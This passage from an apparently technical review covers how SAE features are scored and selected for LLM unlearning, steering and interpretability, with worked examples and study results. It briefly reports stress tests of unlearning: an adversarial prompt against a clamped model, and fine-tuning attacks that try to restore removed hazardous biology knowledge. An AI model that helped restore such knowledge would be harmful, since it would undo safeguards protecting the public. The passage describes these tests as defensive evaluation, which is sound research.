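3. The Fisher information matrix is the average of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The noise has covariance $\sigma^2\mathbf{I}$, so the average is $(\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]/\sigma^2)\,\mathbf{I}$.
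4. The trace adds up the $d$ diagonal entries:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\mathcal{I}(\mathbf{d}_i) = \frac{d}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_i^2\big]$$

Since $d$ and $\sigma^2$ are the same for every feature, ranking by Fisher information and ranking by energy give the same order. The theorem means that the reconstruction is most sensitive to the decoder vectors of high-energy features, but it involves neither the task nor the model's output. It also needs the Gaussian assumption. Muhamed and colleagues note that without it, a small reconstruction error gives only an upper bound on the average squared gradient of the reconstruction loss, which need not be proportional to energy.

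Energy, like the mean difference, depends on the arbitrary length of the decoder vector, but the ratio doesn't as long as the contrast energy stays above $\varepsilon$.

### When the sensitivity factor cancels

The second theorem concerns the model's output. It defines a feature's influence as the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the output with the feature at its normal value and the output with the feature at zero. The assumptions are strong:

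- The output is Gaussian with a fixed variance $s^2$, and setting feature $i$ to the value $a$ shifts its mean by $a\,\mathbf{u}_i$. The vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the same in every context and in both samples.
- A researcher can change one feature while holding the other features and the reconstruction error fixed.
- The reconstruction error is small, and the features are independent enough to ignore interactions.

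For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2s^2$. Ablating a feature with activation $f_i$ moves the mean by $f_i\|\mathbf{u}_i\|$, so

$$\text{Influence}_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{u}_i\|^2}{2s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_i^2\big]$$

The first factor is the feature's sensitivity. The ratio $r_i$ compares one feature on two samples, so this factor is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. $r_i$ therefore equals the feature's influence on task text divided by its influence on contrast text. The factor does not cancel when we compare two different features. For example, C has 28 times A's task energy, but if $\mathbf{u}_A$ is six times as long as $\mathbf{u}_C$, A's sensitivity factor is 36 times as large and A has more influence. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that energy need not rank different features by influence,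 yet their last step ranks the surviving features by task energy.

The method also departs from the theorem by clamping features to a large negative value $-c$ instead of ablating them to zero. Under the same assumptions, clamping moves a feature by $f_i + c$. With $c = 500$, B moves by 515 when it fires and D by 502, so their squared movements differ by only about 5%. Almost all the remaining difference in influence comes from $\mathbf{u}_i$, which the score doesn't measure.

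The straight-line assumption is doubtful too. On the question about bats, Farrell and colleagues saw almost no change as they lowered the feature from 0 to −5. The score for the correct answer began to fall only between −10 and −15, and by −20 the model had switched to a different answer.

### How the constant decides the order

The running example gives these energies and ratios:

| Feature | Task energy | Contrast energy | Ratio with ε = 0.001 | Ratio with ε = 0.1 |
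|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.08 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 4.5 | 0 | 4,500 | 45 |
| C | 22.5 | 21.25 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| D | 0.12 | 0 | 120 | 1.2 |

For example, C's task energy is 900 × 5² / 1,000 = 22.5. Ranking by raw energy puts C far ahead and D last. Ranking by the ratio with the smaller constant gives the order B, D, A, C.

B and D never fire on contrast text, so their ratios are their task energies divided by $\varepsilon$. B ranks above D for any $\varepsilon$, but D ranks above A only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.012. If the percentile step keeps half of the four features, it keeps B and D with the smaller constant and B and A with the larger one. With a constant of 1, A's ratio would fall to 0.8 and C would rank above it.

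Very high ratios are also sensitive to single firings. If B fired once on the 1,000 contrast tokens, with activation 15, its contrast energy would be 15² / 1,000 = 0.225 and its ratio would drop from 4,500 to 20. A sensible $\varepsilon$ is therefore at least the energy that one or two stray firings would produce.

The constant matters less when the ratio is used only as a filter. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2025) first selects the features with the largest difference in firing counts, then removes those whose ratio of summed activations, without squaring, is too low. Ranking the example features by this difference gives A, C, D, B. With any small constant, a minimum ratio of 3 then removes C and leaves A, D, B.

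### What the methods do with the selected features

Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, uses the selected features to detect which inputs to intervene on. For each input, it computes the share of tokens on which at least one of these features fires. It clamps the features to a negative value only if that share is above a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of the shares on contrast texts. At that threshold, about 5% of texts like the contrast texts will also trigger the clamp.

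In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used different features for detection and intervention. They selected ten detection features by the frequency rule, with safe biology as the contrast text. Whenever one of these rises above a small threshold, their Refusal Clamp sets a different feature, which an automatic labeller had associated with refusal, to a negative value. This pushes the model away from the refusal direction. When they attacked the clamped model with an adversarial prompt, it produced gibberish, which suggests that the clamp disrupted the model more than it caused a deliberate refusal.

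Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, used the energy ratio to guide a permanent change to the weights. Their method, SSPU, takes the decoder vectors of the top-ranked features as a "relevant" subspace and those of the features with the lowest task energy as an "irrelevant" one. It then fine-tunes early layers to minimise

$$\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{task}}-\mathbf{c}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{contrast}}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{contrast}}_0\|^2 + \lambda\,\|(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top})\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2$$

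Here $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation vector of the model being changed and $\mathbf{h}_0$ is its original value. The first term moves activations on task text towards $\mathbf{c}$, a random vector inside the irrelevant subspace. The second keeps activations on contrast text where they were. The third penalises any part of the weight change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that lies outside the relevant subspace, whose basis is $\mathbf{U}$. The paper computes the bases of the two subspaces separately, so the subspaces are not guaranteed to be orthogonal, although the paper describes them that way. SSPU used 1,024 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so some overlap is likely.

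CRISP also changes the weights, by fine-tuning the model to suppress the selected features on task text and keep its activations unchanged on contrast text.

### How much they forget and keep

Each row below reports one study's own tests, in per cent, with RMU as the common baseline.

| Method and model | Forgetting test | Original → after | RMU | Retention test | Original → after | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
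| Dynamic SAE Guardrails, Gemma-2-2B-it | WMDP cybersecurity | 100 → 26.7 | 88.0 | Four MMLU subjects | 100 → 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Refusal Clamp, Gemma-2-2B | WMDP biology | 58.6 → 27.2 | 31.5 | Several MMLU subjects | 57.1 → 53.5 | 58.3 |
| SSPU, Gemma-2-2B-it | WMDP cybersecurity | 37.6 → 23.9 | 27.1 | All of MMLU | 56.8 → 55.6 | 56.0 |
| CRISP, Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP biology | 68.3 → 30.9 | 34.5 | School and college biology | 76.8 → 74.1 | 67.8 |

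Scores can be safely compared only within a row. The first row sets the original model's score at 100, while the third gives its plain accuracy on the same subject. Farrell and colleagues tested only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 of 1,273 biology questions for Gemma-2B and 522 for Gemma-2-2B. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against pooling such results with full-benchmark accuracy. They conclude that unmatched experiments do not establish a general advantage for SAE unlearning.

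RMU's results depend heavily on the set-up. On cybersecurity, it looks nearly useless in the first row but brings the same model close to guessing in the third. Muhamed and colleagues attribute its weak result to the small amount of cybersecurity text available for fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, much of their large lead over RMU on that test may be due to a weak baseline. SSPU's lead of 3.2 points is also hard to interpret, since both scores are within about two points of the 25% expected from guessing. Its results on retained abilities are clearer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 43.8% to 42.1% with SSPU and to 39.8% with RMU. The SAE baseline in that study steered a single cybersecurity feature and reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero. The study does not compare SSPU with Dynamic SAE Guardrails.

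None of these headline results isolates the effect of the energy ratio. Muhamed and colleagues come closest in an experiment that changes only the selection rule and clamps features on every input where they fire, with no detector. On average, their rule gave 8% lower accuracy on WMDP biology than the frequency rule, with similar MMLU scores. However, they ran this comparison with 20 and 30 features, while the best setting they had found for the frequency rule on biology used 5.

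Another of their experiments suggests that the detector matters more than the score. They selected features without using activation scores, by searching an online catalogue of feature descriptions for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and taking the top 20 results for each. With the detector in place and its threshold tuned, these features still beat both RMU and the frequency rule.

Retention tests are most informative when they cover knowledge close to what the model should forget. The four MMLU subjects in the first row (history, biology, geography and human ageing) would not reveal damage to harmless computing knowledge. CRISP's test is better because it targets virology for removal and checks general biology, where CRISP kept about six points more than RMU.

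Muhamed and colleagues also ran a closer test on MUSE, a benchmark that measures how well a model forgets particular news articles or the Harry Potter books. On the news articles, the score for knowledge to forget fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for knowledge to keep fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. On the books, the score for knowledge to forget fell from 33.9 to 1.8, and the score for knowledge to keep rose slightly. Word-for-word recall fell by less than half in both cases, and both models missed the benchmark's target for privacy leakage. The two sets of news articles come from the same source, so a feature's ratio there can reflect only what particular articles contain. That may suit the forgetting of documents, but it is little evidence of whether the score finds features for a subject.

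Anyone who holds the model's weights can remove the clamp. Muhamed and colleagues therefore consider attackers who can fine-tune a model only through a provider's interface. To test this case, the researchers fine-tuned models for ten passes over the WMDP biology test questions. The RMU model regained accuracy quickly, while a model clamped only after fine-tuning regained it slowly. When clamping was also active during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near guessing until about the seventh pass.

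The quality of the SAE limits all these methods. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that unlearning is the most sensitive of the SAE evaluations it compares to the SAE's configuration, including its architecture, sparsity and amount of training data. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) changes the SAE's training rather than the score, adding an objective that separates the text to forget from the text to keep. The resulting SAE's top-ranked features were more specific to the material to forget than those of an SAE trained only to reconstruct. The paper's unlearning tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the one in CRISP's row.

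## Testing whether high-scoring features change the output

To learn what one feature does, researchers change only that feature and measure the effect on the output. They can measure the effect directly by running the model again, or estimate it from a gradient. Researchers can learn little about any single feature from the results of unlearning methods, because these methods clamp ten or more features at once, often to large negative values.

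### Ablating and steering one feature

Ablating feature $i$ to zero subtracts $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the original activation vector on every token where the feature fires. This preserves the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If a researcher instead replaced the vector with the SAE's reconstruction without the feature, the reconstruction error would also change the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* accounts for this error by comparing a run that uses the full reconstruction with one that uses the reconstruction without the feature.

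In the toy case with two-entry vectors, ablating feature A, whose decoder vector is (1, 0), changes the activation vector from (5, 4) to (3, 4). Suppose the output of interest is the gap between the model's logits for a right and a wrong answer (logits are the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities), and the rest of the model computes that gap as

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = 0.1\,x_1^2 + 0.2\,x_2$$

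The gap is 2.5 + 0.8 = 3.3 before the ablation and 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 after it, a change of −1.6. On a second prompt, the activation vector is already (3, 4) before the ablation. A doesn't fire there, so ablating it changes nothing. The average effect over the two prompts is −0.8.

Small-step steering measures how sensitive the output is to a feature's decoder direction, whether or not the feature fires. The researcher adds a small multiple of the decoder vector in one run, subtracts it in another, and divides the difference between the two outputs by the distance between the two edits. With steps of 0.1 along A's decoder vector, the first prompt gives (3.401 − 3.201) / 0.2 = 1.0. The second gives 0.6, even though A is inactive on it.

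### The gradient shortcut

Ablating each of 16,384 features on each of 500 prompts would take more than 8 million runs. For each prompt, a gradient computed in one backward pass through the model can approximate the effects of ablating all the features. It contains the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation vector, so the dot product of an edit with the gradient estimates the edit's effect. On the first prompt, the gradient is (1.0, 0.2) and the edit that ablates A is (−2, 0), so the estimate is −2.0, compared with a true change of −1.6. The same gradient works for every other feature because only the edit differs.

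Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the technique of the same name as an approximation to activation patching that takes less compute. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another prompt, while zero ablation replaces it with zero. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy estimated the importance of every connection in a network with only two forward passes and one backward pass.

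Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call the average of these estimates over prompts the intervention attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\mathbf{x})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

Here $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ is the edit, which may differ between prompts. For ablation, it is $-f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ on each token, so the formula combines how strongly a feature fires with how sensitive the output is to it. The energy score omits this sensitivity. For A, the attribution is (−2.0 + 0) / 2 = −1.0, and the true average is −0.8.

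The estimate is too large because the output becomes less sensitive to the first entry as that entry shrinks. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of this kind of error to the layers after the edit. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the edited component itself, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. They add the missing second-order term:

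$$\Delta\cdot\nabla F + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\mathbf{H}\,\Delta$$

The matrix $\mathbf{H}$ holds the second derivatives of the output. In the toy case, the added term is ½ × 0.2 × (−2)² = 0.4, which brings the estimate to −1.6, exactly the true change. The size of the correction relative to the original estimate, here 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2, also helps show when the original estimate is unreliable. When this ratio is near 1, the original estimate may even have the wrong sign. The corrected estimate takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. Zhang and Wang tested it on attention heads and neurons and left SAE features to future work.

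A gradient can also be close to zero for a feature with a large effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components this way, but they still recommend it as a filter before activation patching. The same problem probably arises with Farrell and colleagues' question about bats, because the answer hardly changed until the feature was far below zero.

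### Why activations do not determine the effect

Scores based on activations use only what happens on natural text. An edit can push the activation vector somewhere that natural text never takes it. The two prompts in the toy case are enough to show the problem:

1. The activation vectors are (5, 4) and (3, 4), which differ only in their first entry. The outputs are 3.3 and 1.7.
2. A different model might compute the output as $0.1\,x_1^2 - x_2 + 4.8$. Its outputs on the two prompts are also 3.3 and 1.7.
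3. Any statistic computed from these activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a mean difference or a probe weight, is therefore the same for both models.
4. Steering by one unit along (0, 1) raises the output by 0.2 in the original model and lowers it by 1.0 in the other.

The second model is the first plus −1.2 × ($x_2$ − 4), a term that is zero on both prompts. Any other number in place of −1.2 would fit the data equally well, so the observations are compatible with any effect, positive or negative. Guo and colleagues prove this for every edit whose average lies at least partly outside the span of the differences between observed activation vectors, unless other information rules out the alternative models. Someone with the model's weights can tell these two models apart by computing the gradient at (5, 4), whose second entry is 0.2 in the first model and −1.0 in the second.

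In their experiments, a median of 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed directions. That figure depends partly on how they grouped the data. They compared prompts only within groups with the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. Eleven prompts can span at most ten directions, in activation spaces with 768 to 4,096 dimensions per token. A larger sample would span more of the space, so the figure describes their evaluation and not natural text in general.

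### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

A correlation ranks features without predicting how much an edit will change the output. To get such a prediction, Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that relates the output to how far the activation vector at the last token extends along a feature's decoder vector. The slope is the probe coefficient, and multiplying it by the average edit gives the probe's prediction, $\rho$. They show that the gap between this and the attribution has exactly three parts:

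$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}$$

They give a small example of each, in which the other two parts are zero. The last column shows what the edit would actually do.

| Part of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
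| Omitted-variable term | ($X$, $X$) | Second entry | Add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual arises when the output responds nonlinearly. For example, as $x$ goes from −1 to 1, the output $x^3$ also rises from −1 to 1, so the fitted slope is 1, but the curve's slope at both endpoints is 3.

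The omitted-variable term appears when an edit changes only some of the variables that normally vary together. In this example, the activation vector holds two copies of the same signal, and the probe reads the first while the model uses the second. The copies always match on natural text, so the first predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. Steering changes only the first copy, so the output doesn't change. Feature splitting and absorption can create a similar situation by spreading a concept over several features that vary together. The term also covers tokens that the probe doesn't read. If a feature fires only in the middle of a prompt, a probe on the last token predicts that ablating it has no effect, whatever the true effect is.

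The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because the edit is larger when the feature fires more strongly. In the example, the output is also more sensitive at high activations, which a calculation from the average edit misses. But the probe happens to predict the actual change correctly, while the attribution is twice that size. Setting an activation of 2 to zero is too large an edit for the slope at 2 to predict its effect well. The attribution is exact only for very small edits, so a gap between it and the probe doesn't by itself show that the probe is wrong about a full ablation.

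### How far apart they are in real models

Guo and colleagues tested four models, GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE on one layer. Their eleven tasks ranged from naming a country's capital to subtracting two-digit numbers, though not every task had enough matching prompts for every analysis. They chose features on 7,063 prompts with FDFI, which scores a feature's importance while allowing for correlations with other features. They then used 1,755 other prompts to measure how those features affected the output, defined as the log-probability of the correct answer.

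The median attribution for steering was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficients would also make this ratio small, but in simulations noise alone gave medians of 7% to 23%. Actual steering agreed with the gradient. In all 380 further combinations of feature and task, chosen for their large probe coefficients, the attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect of a small steering step. The median coefficient was roughly 130 to 400 times too large.

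Ablation is a harder test because the edits are bigger. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe's prediction did in 17% to 35%. The probe falls below the 50% expected from guessing because it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive on the last token, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. Averaging over all the tokens in the prompt removes most of these zero predictions, but probes built this way still got the sign wrong in 16% to 54% of cases and usually overstated the effect. In the two Gemma models, the gradient estimate predicted the sign better than the size. Its correlation with the measured effects was about 0.6 in those models, compared with more than 0.9 in GPT-2 and Llama.

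In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter as large. Both changes were close to what the gradient predicted. The researchers picked this example afterwards, using a rule that required the gradient's selection to outperform FDFI's, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

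The agreement weakens as steering gets stronger. When each FDFI-selected feature was steered by its maximum observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of feature-task combinations. At five times that strength, the share rose to 65–74%.

To see whether the gradient also leads to better choices, they selected sets of up to ten features by several rules and ablated them on prompts that the gradient rule had not used. The gradient's sets had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by mean difference in 24, though not on average in Gemma-2-2B. Their advantage over FDFI could have been due to the choice of tasks. The test also favours the gradient, since its sets were chosen to have the largest estimated effect on the same output. A large effect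 on the answer doesn't guarantee a useful intervention, because the edit may damage other answers.

### Input scores and output scores

A gradient needs a specific output, such as the log-probability of a known answer. Arad and colleagues wanted features for steering open-ended text, where there is no single right answer. They start by multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the matrix that produces next-token scores, and keep the 20 tokens that it promotes most. Their *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The *output score* measures whether steering with the feature makes the listed tokens more likely:

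$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Here $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Both $r$ and $p$ are measured on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with a large steering factor. The original value is close to zero on such a prompt, so one forward pass per feature is enough.

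Across 100 features sampled from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and few features scored high on both. One feature that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it repeatedly produced the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Steering with some features that scored high on both also produced words that tend to follow the concept, such as "lenses" from a feature for "contact".

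Without filtering, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Part of this increase is expected, because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and the measure of success. Liu and Deng provide separate evidence that such lists are informative. They ablated features whose decoder vectors promote a coherent group of tokens, and in 88% to 100% of pairs, the logit of the top token changed more than it did for a comparison feature.

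*AxBench* (2025) is a fairer test, a benchmark on which SAE steering had previously done worse than simple baselines. It scores each text for containing the concept, being fluent and following the instruction, then combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so a text that fails any one scores poorly overall. Arad and colleagues used its concepts for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

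| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the originally reported scores. Their filtered features scored 86% higher than their own unfiltered rerun at layer 20 and 21% higher at layer 31. The benchmark also pairs each concept with a particular feature, so filtering out a feature seems to remove its concept too. If so, the filtered average covers fewer and perhaps easier concepts than the scores for the other methods. Prompting still scores far higher than any of these methods.

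Labelled data can further improve feature selection. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised method to select and label SAE features and performed nearly as well as LoRA on *AxBench*. This supports the view that poor feature selection caused much of the original result, although their method loses the advantage of steering without labels.

### Effects that change with the context

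An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* ablates each feature in up to 64 contexts and records how the logits of the whole vocabulary change, which gives one vector per context. If the feature always has the same kind of effect, the vectors point in nearly the same direction and their average pairwise cosine is close to 1. If not, the paper tests for other patterns, such as vectors that point in two opposite directions or lie in a space of a few dimensions.

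The study used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. One set of 239 features came from tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Only 3 of these features had a consistent direction. Another 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions, and the rest had diffuse effects or no pattern the method could classify. The other set came from a task about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, 25 had a consistent direction, although between 14% and 36% had some simpler structure, depending on the SAE.

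Many of these features still mattered for the task. On a task of matching words to labels, ablating nine selected features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps with copying may raise the logit for "apple" on one prompt and for "car" on another, so its effects on the full vocabulary point in different directions across prompts even if it helps the correct answer every time. Such a feature could have a large attribution for the correct answer but be useless for steering towards any particular word.

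Steering can also show that a feature's label is misleading. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined features that activated most strongly on an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering with these features produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model.

### Shortlisting, ranking and confirming

Activation scores are still useful. Ablating a feature that never fires on the task text cannot change the output there, so researchers can use activations to rule out most of an SAE's features with little compute. They don't have to choose an output or an edit first, and they can reuse the same stored activations for many tasks. Guo and colleagues regard activation scores as a way to find candidates. They also applied their gradient rule only to features that fired often enough, and a mean difference did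 about as well as the gradient in one of their four models.

Activations also provide information that a gradient alone lacks. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on true-or-false statements that it was told to answer wrongly. They ranked features by how closely their decoder vectors aligned with a probe for truth, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only on the probe list and 1% for random ones.

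Neither ranking accounted for how strongly the features fired. When the researchers combined alignment with activation, the top 16 features flipped 17.6% of the answers, more than the 16 that scored well on both lists. Removing a feature with a large gradient but a tiny activation barely changes the output, so the attribution for ablation multiplies gradient by activation.

The cost advantage over gradients is modest, since one backward pass per prompt covers every feature. It is much larger over direct ablation. A practical procedure therefore uses all three:

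1. Shortlist a few hundred features by activation score, using well-matched task and contrast texts. The list should be long, since the feature with the largest effect may rank well below the top. For steering, it is worth adding features with high output scores even if they rarely fire on the task, because steering doesn't require a feature to fire.
2. Choose the output and the exact edit, then rank the shortlist by intervention attribution. Recording the estimate for each prompt as well as the average shows whether positive and negative effects cancel out.
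3. Ablate or steer with the top 20 or so on prompts that played no part in the first two steps. Features picked at random, with similar firing rates and strengths, provide a baseline. The same edits on contrast text reveal unwanted damage.

Ranking the features on 500 prompts takes 500 backward passes, and testing the 20 features on another 500 prompts takes about 10,000 runs. Ablating every feature would take more than 8 million runs.

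The last step has to use the steering strength the researcher intends to use in practice. Guo and colleagues checked how often the feature with the largest attribution also had the largest steering effect per unit of distance. When they steered by one standard deviation, the two matched in all 28 combinations of model and task. They matched in 16 when the distance equalled the feature's maximum activation, and in only 5 at five times that. Picking a feature at random would succeed in about 3. For strong edits, testing many candidates is therefore safer than relying on the ranking.

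Testing features one at a time can also miss those that substitute for one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features that they could suppress individually without harming unrelated control tasks. Suppressing all three together at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. If a feature seems to have no effect alone, the researcher therefore needs to ablate it together with its likely substitutes.

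## Building a nearest-neighbour graph from decoder vectors

Features that can substitute for one another often add similar directions to the activation vector, so a search for a feature's likely substitutes can start by comparing its decoder vector with the others. A nearest-neighbour graph stores the results for a whole dictionary. Each node is a feature, and edges connect it to the features whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own.

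### The algorithm and its cost

The input is the decoder matrix, with one row for each of the $F$ features and $d$ columns.

1. Drop the dead features, meaning those that never fire on a large sample of text.
2. Divide each row by its length. The dot product of two rows is now their cosine.
3. Take a block of rows, such as 4,096, and multiply it by the transpose of the whole matrix. The result contains the cosine of every feature in the block with every feature in the dictionary.
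4. Set each feature's cosine with itself to minus infinity, so that it can't be its own neighbour.
5. For each feature in the block, store the $k$ highest cosines and the features they belong to. Discard the rest and move on to the next block.
6. Turn the lists into edges.

The last step can be done in three ways, because feature $i$ may have $j$ on its list without being on $j$'s. A directed graph keeps the edge from $i$ to $j$. An either-way graph joins two features if at least one is on the other's list, and a mutual graph joins them only if both are. With $k = 10$, no feature in a mutual graph has more than ten edges, and some may have none. In an either-way graph every feature has at least ten, and those on many lists can have hundreds.

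Suppose the four features of the running example have these decoder cosines:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.09 | – | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.14 | – | 0.28 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.28 | – |

With $k = 1$, A and D are each other's nearest neighbours, C's nearest neighbour is A, and B's is C. The mutual graph has one edge, A–D, while the either-way graph connects all four features in a chain. D ranked last by mean difference, but its edge to A, which ranked first, is a reason to test it.

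The SAE that Liu and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. Storing similarities for all of the roughly 4.3 billion directed pairs would take about 17 GB at four bytes each, but a block of 4,096 rows needs only 1.1 GB. The finished neighbour lists for $k = 10$ have 655,360 entries and take about 5 MB. The whole calculation requires around 10 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a larger exact comparison, between 425,984 decoder vectors and 256,768 token vectors, that stayed within 16 GB of memory by processing features in blocks of 4,096.

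Approximate search sorts the vectors into regions in advance and compares each feature only with those in nearby regions, so it can miss some true neighbours. For 65,536 features it would save only a few seconds. But the number of pairs grows with the square of $F$, so 34 million features of the same length take about 260,000 times as much work, or six days instead of two seconds. Templeton and colleagues found that only about 12 million features in their largest SAE were alive, and dropping the dead ones cuts the work to roughly an eighth. A researcher who needs neighbours only for a shortlist of 300 features can still use exact search, because 300 times 34 million is about 10 billion cosines, little more than twice the full comparison for 65,536 features. Approximate search is worth using for complete graphs over millions of features, and the researcher can then estimate how many neighbours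 it misses by running exact search on a random thousand features.

### Why compare decoder vectors and not encoder vectors

Steering and ablation change the activation vector along decoder directions, so features with similar decoder vectors have similar effects on it. Their encoder vectors can still be very different, because an encoder vector also has to cancel the overlap with other features. In the earlier toy case, the decoder vectors of A and B have a cosine of 0.6, but their encoder vectors, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), have a cosine of −0.6. The negative entry in A's encoder vector subtracts what B already accounts for. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares decoder vectors for this reason.

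*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a study of more than 600 SAEs, makes the most detailed case for the decoder. Across SAE families, the median angle between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors ranged from 24° to 50° (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64).

They also argue that training tends to remove duplicate encoder vectors but not duplicate decoder vectors. Two features with the same encoder vector and offset always have the same activation, so a single feature whose decoder vector is the sum of theirs would give the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. If both have activation 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, the Templeton penalty falls from 2 to about 1.73. Two features with the same decoder vector that fire on different tokens can both remain, because merging them in this way would not lower the penalty.

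Zhang and Wang found two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, with a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of only 0.21. One fired on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". On a sample of text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Steering with each feature on prompts where neither was active raised the logit of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the changes the two features caused across the output had a cosine of 0.94. A graph built from encoder vectors would probably miss this link.

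One test of whether decoder similarity also tracks meaning used a language model to describe what each feature fires on, then compared the descriptions for 95,206 pairs of features. Features with more similar decoder vectors tended to have more similar descriptions, but the relationship was loose. The rank correlation between decoder cosine and description similarity was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of 136 SAEs. The test used only decoder cosines, so it doesn't show that encoder cosines would do worse.

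One of Zhang and Wang's arguments is weaker. They conclude that the need for sparsity, more than meaning, determines where encoder vectors point, because activation vectors cluster around a mean direction and an encoder vector close to that direction would make its feature fire on nearly everything. But by their own measurements, decoder vectors are just as close to perpendicular to the mean activation, with median angles of 90° to 94° for decoders and 88° to 93° for encoders.

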